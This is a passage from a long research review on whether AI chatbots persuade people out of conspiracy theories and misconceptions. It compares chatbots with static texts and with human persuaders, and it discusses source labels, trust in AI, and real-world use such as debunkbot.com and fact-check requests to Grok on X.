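The amount of information could explain Hackenburg and colleagues' result, since a nine-minute conversation can hold far more than a 200-word text. Written material can also change beliefs when there is enough of it. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues gave conservative Republicans about 24 short lessons on election security and fraud claims in the four days before the 2024 US election. A comparison group studied the three branches of government. Among all 871 participants, the election lessons raised confidence in US elections by 9.6 points and in the 2020 result by 10.9. The rise was about 15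 points among those who started out distrustful. Shorter corrections had mostly failed to shift these beliefs. In one earlier study, fact-checks of Trump's claims about 2020 didn't make Republicans more confident in elections.

"Durably" in the title slightly overstates the result. Two weeks later, only about a third of the gain remained, 3.6 points for elections in general and 3.4 for 2020. These figures may understate the lasting effect, because the researchers counted everyone who didn't come back as unchanged. Trump's win in the meantime also probably made Republicans in both groups more trusting.

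Unlike readers of a leaflet, participants also took a quiz after each lesson, earned money for correct answers, and could ask an AI assistant questions. Any of these might have helped. Stagnaro and colleagues also didn't compare the lessons with a dialogue, such as the ones Hopkins and colleagues used against election denial. Their results are better evidence that a lot of factual material can change a belief tied to party loyalty than that text can replace conversation.

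More material doesn't guarantee more persuasion. The psychology passage was about as long as the dialogue but still did 10 points worse. In the three-country HPV trial, the usual chatbot wrote 821 words on average, more than any of the official texts, but did no better than those texts.

Time spent seems to matter even less. Parents spent 69 seconds longer with the usual HPV chatbot than with the official text, and people in the bowel cancer trial spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the GPT-4.1 message. The extra time brought no detectable benefit in either trial. Sehgal and colleagues, however, mention an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot beat a CDC brochure and parents spent much longer with the chatbot. But people chose how long to stay, so longer use could reflect interest as well as cause persuasion.

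The experiments may also have made text seem more effective than it would be in everyday use, because participants had to look at it. Both of Sehgal and colleagues' trials required at least three minutes on the material, and few people spend that long on a leaflet unless they are paid to. A chatbot may hold some people's attention for longer, since Corbett and Tangen's participants rated the dialogue more engaging than the passage, by 85 points to 75. But it may put others off altogether. In the HPV trial, 39 parents given the usual chatbot and 33 given the brief one opened the survey but dropped out before finishing, compared with 9 given the text.

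The remaining explanation, how well the text fits the reader's own reasons, accounts for more of the pattern. Parents who hesitate over a vaccine tend to have similar worries, and a health agency that has heard them for years can answer most of them on one page. The same is true of genetically modified food. If the page already covers a parent's main worry, a chatbot gains little by tailoring its answer to that worry. The fact lists about the shootings did worst in the table. A believer might be relying on a rumour only days old, and 15 general facts about the event were unlikely to address it. In the larger HPV trial, the averages were close, but the dialogue produced significantly more increases in intention of over 30 points than the brochure did. Some of these may have been in parents with an unusual worry that the brochure didn't mention, which would fit this explanation.

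If tailoring the correction to the reader is what matters, much of the benefit may not require a conversation. In *Just the Facts*, a single message that answered the believer's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. As with static text, the reader can't reply to the message, but a model has to write a new one for each person.

The psychology myths fit this explanation less well. People's reasons for thinking they use 10% of their brains are probably no harder to predict than their reasons for avoiding a vaccine, yet the dialogue still clearly outperformed the static text. This may be because Corbett and Tangen's passages were indirect. If so, a text that addressed the usual reasons one by one would have narrowed the gap. Being able to reply may also help more with some misconceptions than with others.

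## Compared with human persuaders

Several recent experiments have found that chatbots are more persuasive than people, but the result depends heavily on which people they are compared with. A chatbot can outdo an average stranger much more easily than an expert, and outdoing either would not show that it is more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

Only experiments in which real people do the persuading can test how chatbots compare with human persuaders. *Artificial Influence?* had no human persuaders, despite its subtitle, "Comparing AI and Human Persuasion in Reducing Belief Certainty". GPT-4o held every conversation, and the researchers varied only who participants thought they were talking to.

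### Strangers in a live quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online, 888 as quiz takers and 354 as persuaders. The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers, on trivia, illusions and predictions about future events. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders, both human and AI, were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for.

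| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for a right answer or a wrong one. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 3.5 percentage points more often with Claude when that answer was right (95% interval 0.8 to 6.1), and 10.3 points more often when it was wrong (5.9 to 14.8). People who took the quiz alone already got 70% of the answers right, so an honest persuader had less room to make a difference. The larger gap for wrong answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude was better at deceiving people than at informing them.

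The half of the experiment in which persuaders argued for right answers is more relevant to correcting misconceptions, and Claude's lead there was small. A chatbot's lead over humans may also depend on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was no better than the human persuaders at steering people towards right answers, but the comparison wasn't randomized because the human persuaders came from the original experiment.

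Claude's lead also shrank by about one percentage point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly 4 by the tenth question. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, and people who had recognized one bad argument trusted Claude less afterwards. A chatbot that always argued for the truth might keep its lead longer.

The human persuaders were paid, which gave them a reason to try, but they had little information to argue with. They knew which answer was correct but not necessarily why, and Liu and colleagues banned web searches. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The quiz takers were also easier to persuade than people who have believed in a conspiracy theory for years, since they had little reason to be attached to a wrong answer about trivia.

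*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on puzzles about physics, probability and logic. Participants discussed each puzzle with an adviser for up to five minutes and then learned the correct answer. They went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants, who may not have understood the puzzles well. In a pilot, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. One human adviser used faulty reasoning to talk a participant into the correct answer.

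### Why earlier studies found no difference

Earlier results were much less favourable to AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and humans was g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a scale with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average is less than half a point in the models' favour, and the upper end of the interval is about 2 points.

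This average is weak evidence about conversations with current chatbots. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, and five of the 12 used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In some comparisons, participants only rated how effective a message seemed. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that models did relatively better in conversation than in single messages, but warn that 12 comparisons are too few to separate the effects of format, topic and model.

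One of the seven studies was an early version of the quiz experiment. Another was a debate experiment, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) first described in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. People debated an assigned topic with either another person or GPT-4, and in some debates one side received basic demographic information about its opponent. Without that information, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over human debaters. The experiment measured agreement with positions on debatable issues, so it can't show who is better at correcting a factual error. The same limitation applies to *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which people and models were about equally persuasive in Hebrew discussions of policy. With only 200 participants, that study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

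### Champions and professionals

The best evidence on skilled persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much more agreement shifted after these discussions than after a chat about a non-political topic.

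| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
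| AI (several recent models) | Instructions to provide information | about 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals they expected to argue best and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even after this practice, the AI was 4.1 points more persuasive than the debaters in the same study.

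No individual clearly beat the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, counting the coached debaters twice, and all were below the AI's average. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which could hide an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance.

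The AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Neither lead remained large. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the AI's lead was 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). When participants in the charity experiment received another £1, their earlier conversations with Claude or a canvasser had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

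These experiments are strong evidence that AI can beat expert persuaders, at least in a text chat about politics, but they don't show that it can beat subject experts. If a debater spread eight hours of research over all ten proposals, that left less than an hour for each. A historian who has spent years on the Kennedy assassination would start with far more knowledge, and might recognize a believer's evidence immediately. The participants also didn't necessarily hold a misconception, since a policy proposal can be a good or bad idea without being true or false.

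### How much of the lead is speed?

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of its replies to an average of 92 seconds and cut them to about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

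The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The human and AI groups that made more claims also tended to persuade more, whether or not the claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver. That is plausible, but they made the replies both shorter and slower, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more. Long waits may have bored people or made the AI seem less sure of itself.

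The chat rules also slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for their partner. Outside an experiment, an expert who often hears the same objections could keep a file of good answers.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) gave human persuaders and GPT-4o the same fact-checked arguments about immigration and had each try to move someone towards the middle of a seven-point scale. The humans could earn a $1 bonus for succeeding. A third group only read the arguments. Walter found no significant difference between the three groups in how close people ended up to the middle.

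This modestly supports the suggestion in *Just the Facts* that people might persuade about as well as a model if they had comparable evidence. Each group had fewer than 300 people, so the study could have missed a real difference. Within each group, the movement towards the middle was statistically significant after the AI chat and the text but not after the human chat. The human persuaders were also on the opposite side of the immigration debate from their partners, so some may have been reluctant to argue for the middle.

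The AI's speed may matter less for correcting conspiracy theories than for politics, since shorter messages worked about as well in *Just the Facts*. A person who knew the right answer to a believer's objection might therefore do well with a few sentences. But even the shortened conversations contained 588 words from the model, while a coached debater wrote only about

59 × 4.7 = 277 words,

multiplying the average length of a reply by the average number of replies. Nobody has shown that so little text is enough, and finding the right answer to an unusual objection may be harder for a person than typing it.

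### People who know the subject, or the believer

People who write corrections on social media can look things up first. On X, volunteers write short notes with sources to correct misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI system that wrote 1,614 of these notes between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared the AI notes with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. Each rating counted as 0 (not helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 1 (helpful).

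Politically neutral and left-leaning users rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, even though the AI's notes were labeled as AI. Right-leaning users rated them only about 0.01 higher. The AI's notes did particularly well on health and conspiracy theories, topics with established sources to cite.

This is closer to correcting misconceptions than arguing about policy is, but the notes are static corrections, and the volunteers weren't professional fact-checkers. The ratings also come from people who chose to judge notes, and they don't show whether anyone who believed the original post changed their mind.

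Research on doctors has a similar limitation. According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, many studies rated chatbots' answers to medical questions as more complete or helpful than doctors', though doctors matched or beat them on some specialized questions. But a patient can find an explanation helpful and still refuse a vaccine. Written answers also leave out much of what a doctor does in person. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, which compared a chatbot with doctors who prepare patients for a scan, cites eye contact, tone of voice and the ability to notice when someone is confused or anxious.

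No experiment seems to have compared a chatbot with a believer's own doctor, a professional fact-checker or a friend at correcting a false belief, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether chatbots are more persuasive than people we trust. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to persuaders the audience already knows, because a relationship can make a message unusually effective.

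A friend may know less about the subject than a chatbot, and may even share the false belief. But a friend can bring up the subject again next month, and may know that the believer's doubts about vaccines started with a relative's bad experience in hospital. An experiment that gave friends and chatbots the same ten minutes in a text chat would probably underestimate how persuasive friends are, because it would leave out most of the ways friends influence each other.

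## Trust in the chatbot

A friend might be more persuasive than a chatbot partly because people trust the friend more. Trust could affect a correcting dialogue through the source label, which is what researchers tell people about who is speaking, or through how much people trust AI in general. Experiments on the label have had conflicting results. The evidence on general trust is more consistent. People who trust AI more tend to change their minds more, and this seems to hold when the AI is wrong as well.

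### Does an AI label help?

Ballot and colleagues list three good reasons to expect an argument to be more persuasive when people think it comes from a machine. People tend to argue back less when a speaker seems less like a person. They can concede a point to a machine without losing face. Many also assume machines are impartial, a mental shortcut psychologists call the machine heuristic. If these reasons explain much of the 2024 result, the same arguments should work less well when people think a human is making them.

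Boissin and colleagues tested this with 955 people, of whom 506 believed a conspiracy theory and 449 held some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers randomly varied whether they introduced the speaker as an AI or as an "expert", and whether the model wrote in a neutral style or imitated a person. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. The researchers conclude that people were persuaded by the facts.

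The label "expert" could mean a human or an AI. Of the participants who saw it, 45% later wrote about the speaker as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people quit the study under the expert label (47.5%) than under the AI label (42.7%), but there was still no difference between the labels when the researchers counted everyone who quit as keeping their original belief.

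The researchers also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations fit the data, of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. This is weaker evidence against a label effect than it sounds, because the rival explanation included the label, the style and every combination of these with the type of belief, and the method penalizes an explanation for each unnecessary part. The margin of error is a better guide. It was about 2.4 points either way for the estimated difference between the two types of belief, and should have been similar for the comparison of labels, which split the same people into two large groups. The experiment could therefore have missed a label effect of 1 or 2 points, but probably not one of 6.

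Ballot and colleagues found an effect of about that size, but in the opposite direction to the one they had predicted. They recruited American and British adults who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them for three rounds. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. They made these human identities believable with backstories, delayed replies and a study that was open only during office hours. In both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote the replies to sound human, including spelling mistakes, so that the groups would differ only in what they were told about the speaker.

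| What participants thought they were talking to | Participants | Average change in belief (points) | Ended below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 182 | −12.9 | 18% |
| An AI | 185 | −7.1 | 12% |
| An AI, on an unrelated topic | 187 | +0.8 | under 1% |

Belief fell 5.9 points further with the human label than with the AI label (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). It made no difference which of the three humans people thought they were talking to.

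The main weakness is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. This filter applied only to the human-label group, and it may have kept the people who are easiest to convince of anything. The excluded participants had started with about the same level of belief as the others, but that says little about how readily they change their minds. Suppose they had all kept exactly the same belief. The average fall in the whole human-label group would then have been

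(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) ÷ 269 = 8.7 points,

which is only 1.7 points more than in the AI-label group and could easily be due to chance. If they had instead moved as far as the people with the AI label, the gap would have been about 4 points. The human label probably did help in this experiment, but by less than the published figure suggests.

Participants also rated the speaker's neutrality on a seven-point scale, and those with the human label rated it 0.68 points higher. Each extra point of neutrality was associated with a further 5.65-point fall in belief, so neutrality could account for about 0.68 × 5.65 = 3.8 points, or nearly two thirds of the gap. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone whose mind has just changed may well decide that the speaker was fair, so the ratings could be a result of persuasion as much as a cause.

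### Do the two experiments conflict?

Neither study found that correcting dialogues work because people think of the speaker as an AI, so the machine heuristic can't be what makes them effective. This agreement matters more than their conflict over whether an AI label makes the dialogue less effective. Boissin and colleagues mention that *Artificial Influence?* also found AI-written corrections more persuasive when people thought they came from a human expert, so two experiments found that an AI label reduces effectiveness and one did not.

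Ballot and colleagues suggest that the topic may explain the difference. People are warier of AI advice on health than on most topics, and a theory about a vaccine matters more to their own lives than one about the Kennedy assassination. Ballot and colleagues also suspect that people trusted chatbots less by the time of their study. Both explanations are plausible, but neither team tested them. The participants also differed, since everyone in the second experiment disliked the COVID-19 vaccine.

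The rewriting may also have put people off the AI. Ballot and colleagues told the second model to cut compliments, not to acknowledge the participant's view and to add small errors. A hurried person might write like that, but it is odd for a chatbot. However, Boissin and colleagues used similar instructions for their human-like style and found that the style worked equally well under either label. This counts against the explanation.

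The label matters less than this disagreement implies for anyone who wants to use a chatbot to correct false beliefs, because calling a chatbot a journalist would be a lie. With the honest label, there was still a 7-point fall among people with a personal stake in the subject.

### People who distrust AI

In the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues told all participants that they were talking to an AI, so they could check whether people who distrusted AI resisted it more. They examined many traits, including age, education, political views, religiosity and experience with AI. When they analyzed these together, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently made a difference. People with more of either kind of trust changed their minds more.

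The effect was smaller among people who distrusted AI, but it did not disappear. For those with minimal trust in AI, the estimated falls in belief ranged from 6.7 to 13.6 points, with a median of 9.8, compared with average falls of 16.8 and 12.3 points in the two experiments. The estimates for this group come from a causal forest, a method that looks for groups of people who respond differently and estimates an effect for each combination of traits. The range shows how the estimates vary among people with minimal trust who differ in other traits, such as age and how much the theory matters to them. It is not a confidence interval, and the real uncertainty is greater. These figures also predate the corrections to the data.

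The result for institutions is harder to interpret because the researchers asked about institutional trust only in the second experiment, and only after the conversation. A person who has just decided that the government didn't stage the 11 September attacks has a new reason to trust the government. The dialogue may have raised institutional trust among the people it persuaded, which would produce the same pattern even if trust had no influence on persuasion. The result for trust in AI doesn't have this problem because participants reported that trust at the start.

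Ballot and colleagues found a similar link. Among participants who saw the AI label, those who agreed more with statements such as "I trust AI more than humans when discussing my beliefs" changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). However, participants rated these statements after the conversation, so the finding has the same weakness as the institutional trust result. The researchers also recruited only people who had used chatbots before, which leaves out those who distrust them too much to try one.

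In the revised version of their paper on bunking, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued. They measured this as a swing, the rise in belief after bunking plus the fall after a correcting dialogue. The swing was about 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust. In the first experiment, the total swing was 13.6 + 12.1 = 25.7 points. An early version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), covered three experiments and reported that trust in AI had no consistent influence, which seemed to contradict the evidence above.

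The two findings may be compatible. The early version seems to have tested whether trust changed the effect of correction *relative to* bunking. If trust strengthens both by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same and the analysis would show no effect of trust. But both analyses were exploratory, and they measured trust with a single question about whether people "generally trust AI technologies like ChatGPT".

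Trusting AI isn't the same as using it a lot. In the pooled analysis, the swing was about 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in use. Frequent users may have learned from experience that chatbots make mistakes, or they may have been harder to persuade to begin with.

### Lowering trust on purpose

None of these comparisons can show that trust itself makes people easier to persuade, because people who trust AI differ from others in many ways. For example, they may be more trusting of everyone. Researchers could test this better by randomly varying people's trust and then measuring how their beliefs change.

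Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that Boissin and her team planned to test an AI presented as hostile or untrustworthy. She also cautioned that their original result "does not mean that source effects never matter". *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a similar experiment, in which 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with GPT-4.1 for three rounds in December 2025 and January 2026. The misconceptions included the claims that tax cuts pay for themselves and that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for citizens. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to invent evidence.

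Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political side they opposed. The strongest version of this message added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inauguration and saw a photograph of him with Trump. All the facts and photographs were real, so someone could easily make such an attack without lying.

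On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 without a warning and by 0.86 after the strongest one. The warning therefore removed

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 28%

of the effect (95% interval 16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. A milder warning about partisan bias removed 23% of the effect. The effect was significantly smaller after either partisan warning than after a general statement that AI can be biased, so participants seem to have cared about *which* way the model might lean. The general statement resembles the mild warning in *Just the Facts*, which also made little difference.

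People who read the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more than others did. That fits the 2024 results, in which distrustful people still changed their beliefs, since someone who argues with a chatbot has to read its replies. But the warned people also had a reason to look for flaws, and they probably found more of them or were less willing to concede.

General trust in AI probably wasn't the main cause, because the strongest warning lowered it only slightly (d = 0.10). The warning affected people who had trusted AI before the experiment as much as those who hadn't. People can apparently keep trusting chatbots for most purposes while doubting what one says about taxes.

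Distrust may also be greatest among the people who most need correction. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change and then rated how credible its answers were. Ratings were highest among people who already accepted the scientific consensus, paid attention to climate change, were familiar with ChatGPT or were younger. These traits mattered more than how the answers were written, although people rated positive and detailed answers somewhat higher.

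This could be a serious limitation if people who reject climate science also dismiss a chatbot that explains it. However, credibility ratings partly measure agreement, since someone who accepts the consensus will rate an answer that repeats it as more credible. The ratings also don't show whose beliefs changed, and the 2024 participants changed their minds about theories they had rated at 50 or above. Wang linked familiarity to higher ratings, but frequent users changed their beliefs less in the pooled bunking analysis, so a person may find a chatbot credible without being persuaded much by it.

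### Why trust also helps errors

Trust makes a chatbot's answers more persuasive whether they are correct or wrong. When people can't check a claim, how much they believe it depends on how reliable they think the source is, and they have to judge that without knowing whether the claim is true.

Suppose Anna thinks a conspiracy theory is 80% likely to be true, or odds of 4 to 1, and a chatbot tells her it is false. If she thinks the chatbot is right about such things 80% of the time, its answer is four times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, so her odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If she thinks it is right only 60% of the time, her belief falls only to 73%. Now suppose Ben thinks the same theory is 20% likely and a chatbot tells him it is true. His belief rises to 50% with the higher level of trust and to 27% with the lower. For both of them, greater trust increases the change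 in belief from 7 points to 30, although the chatbot has corrected Anna and may have misled Ben.

If trust boosts the persuasiveness of a chatbot's true and false claims equally, raising it does more good than harm only when the chatbot is right often enough to make up for its errors. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time can still do a lot of damage if a wrong answer persuades a patient to give up cancer treatment. Trust can also reinforce itself, since participants in the bunking experiments trusted AI more after the conversation, particularly if it had argued for the conspiracy theory.

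Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's conversational style can create this kind of misplaced trust. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one answer claimed ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy at treating cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

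Liao and Sundar explain this with the *negative* machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or recognize emotions. A conversational style makes this assumption less likely to come to mind, so people have one less reason to be cautious. The machine heuristic in the experiments on labels also rests on machines being unlike people, but it concerns their impartiality and makes people trust them more.

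The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the assistant:

- no way to verify the answer,
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong,
- a button that people had to click to check the answer before they could continue, or
- a button that they could click if they wanted to.

The icon alone didn't reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check the answer. Nearly half of those who had a choice did so. They may already have been suspicious, so checking may not have caused the drop. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose who had to use it.

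Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the tool helped people tell true answers from false ones. A tool that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result. In a correcting dialogue, where most of the chatbot's claims are true, that kind of doubt would keep people from giving up the misconception. A useful tool has to lower trust in false answers and maintain or raise trust in true ones.

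In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot with either a warm or a neutral style answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could look for answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers even when they could check them, and some rejected right ones. Whether they checked depended more on how much they had trusted chatbots beforehand than on the answer itself. Some people checked every time and others never did. An optional button for checking answers will therefore tend to miss the people who need it most, those who trust the chatbot by default. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers paid participants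 for each answer, right or wrong, which gave them little reason to check.

Participants agreed more with the warm chatbot than with the neutral one when the chatbot was wrong. Warmth is therefore a poor way to improve a chatbot that corrects false beliefs. It didn't seem to make corrections more persuasive in *Just the Facts*, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate.

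People who checked by asking another AI tended to get more questions right, while those who searched the web didn't. This is a correlation, and the people who asked a second AI may have been better at using such tools. A second chatbot can also repeat the first one's mistake, and someone who trusts AI by default will see the matching answers as confirmation.

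## Who takes part, and what ordinary chatbots tell them

In most experiments on chatbots that correct false beliefs, researchers paid people to talk to a model and instructed the model to argue with them. In everyday life, people who distrust chatbots can avoid them, and the chatbots that others use have no instruction to correct anyone. How much good everyday conversations do therefore depends on who starts them and what an ordinary chatbot says.

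### Visitors to a public debunking site

When Costello, Pennycook and Rand published their 2024 experiments, they also set up a website, debunkbot.com, where anyone could describe a conspiracy theory and have a similar conversation with GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the data from the site's first four months, when news coverage brought in over 30,000 visitors.

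Dollman's charts suggest that only about one in ten of them finished the conversation. Many of the rest seem to have left after describing a theory, since the ten most common theories alone account for more than 15,000 mentions. 34% of respondents told the researchers not to use their data. Dollman regrets this, because people suspicious enough to withhold their answers are the ones researchers would most like to study.

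The people who stayed were not representative of the American public. Their average age was 48, 89% were white, and more of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 11.5% were on the Republican side. The sample's makeup probably reflects who reads news stories about a paper in *Science*, so different publicity might have attracted a different group.

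By the end of the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 17% were more certain, and the rest hadn't changed. The site had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the model's arguments. Some visitors had no misconception to correct. The site accepted people who rated their theory below 50, and 6% rated it 0 both before and after. Another 3% rated it 50 both times, which is the slider's default position. The most common pair of answers was 100 and 100, from 9% of respondents, and Dollman suspects some of them were joking.

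The site's presentation may have made people more stubborn. Its front page said "Test your beliefs against an AI", which Dollman thinks turned the conversation into a contest that visitors won by not changing their minds. The results are weak evidence that a chatbot can also correct the beliefs of unpaid volunteers, and better evidence that a public website won't automatically reach the people who hold the beliefs it is meant to correct.

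### Reach, completion and effect

The total effect of a correcting chatbot is the number of people it reaches, multiplied by the share who finish and by the average change in belief among those who do. Suppose a social network shows 100,000 believers an advertisement for a chatbot, and 1% of them click on it. If one in ten of those then finishes, as on debunkbot.com, the number who complete the dialogue is

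100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 100.

In the experiment on the Trump shooting, the dialogue lowered belief by about 7 points and a list of facts lowered it by 1.4. At 7 points each, these 100 people account for a total fall of 700 points, or 0.007 points for each person who saw the advertisement. If the network had printed the list in the advertisement, 500 readers, or 0.5% of the audience, would have produced the same total.

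The 1% is made up, and one in ten may be too pessimistic for real believers, because many visitors to debunkbot.com were only curious. Adding up points treats a 1-point fall in ten people as equal to a 10-point fall in one person, although the larger change is more likely to affect what someone does. People who choose to finish may also be easier to persuade than paid participants, or they may already be so sceptical that their belief has little room to fall.

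Still, doubling the completion rate does as much good as doubling the effect on belief, and a rate of one in ten leaves plenty of room to improve. Most research has focused on the effect.

### Asking a chatbot to check a post

A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to attract them to a special website. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). That is roughly a fifth of all adults. In a poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to check claims.

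Much of the evidence about real requests comes from X, where users can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply and get a public answer. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok or Perplexity's similar account between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. The news site Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

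In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in all languages, from March to May 2025. They classified 17.8% of the requests as attempts to verify something, a higher share than Renault and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies used different definitions and dates. About 77% of users in the sample asked Grok only once. Grok's answers are public, but the typical reply was seen 44 times and got no likes, so the answers mostly serve the person who asked.

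Speed is Grok's main advantage over the volunteers who write corrections on X. Its median response time was under three minutes, while volunteer corrections that other users rated helpful came a median of 21 hours after the original post. Grok also answers many doubts that volunteers don't address. Volunteers wrote notes on only 4.9% of the posts in the sample, and on about 10% of those that someone had asked Grok to verify.

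However, someone who asks whether a post is true probably doubts it already. A correcting dialogue is meant for people who hold a misconception, and they have little reason to ask. *Fact-check?* (2026) also mentions spot-checks in which users seemed to tag the chatbot to mock the post's author. The author of a false post may see Grok's reply, but Bobek and colleagues didn't measure whether it changed anyone's mind.

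People also choose which chatbot to ask. Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. This choice could help each chatbot reach an audience that trusts it, but people could also pick the one they expect to agree with them.

The choice matters because the two chatbots often disagree. On posts that both assessed, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and on 13.6% one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals on 54.5% of ratings and Perplexity on 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with each other on 64.0%.

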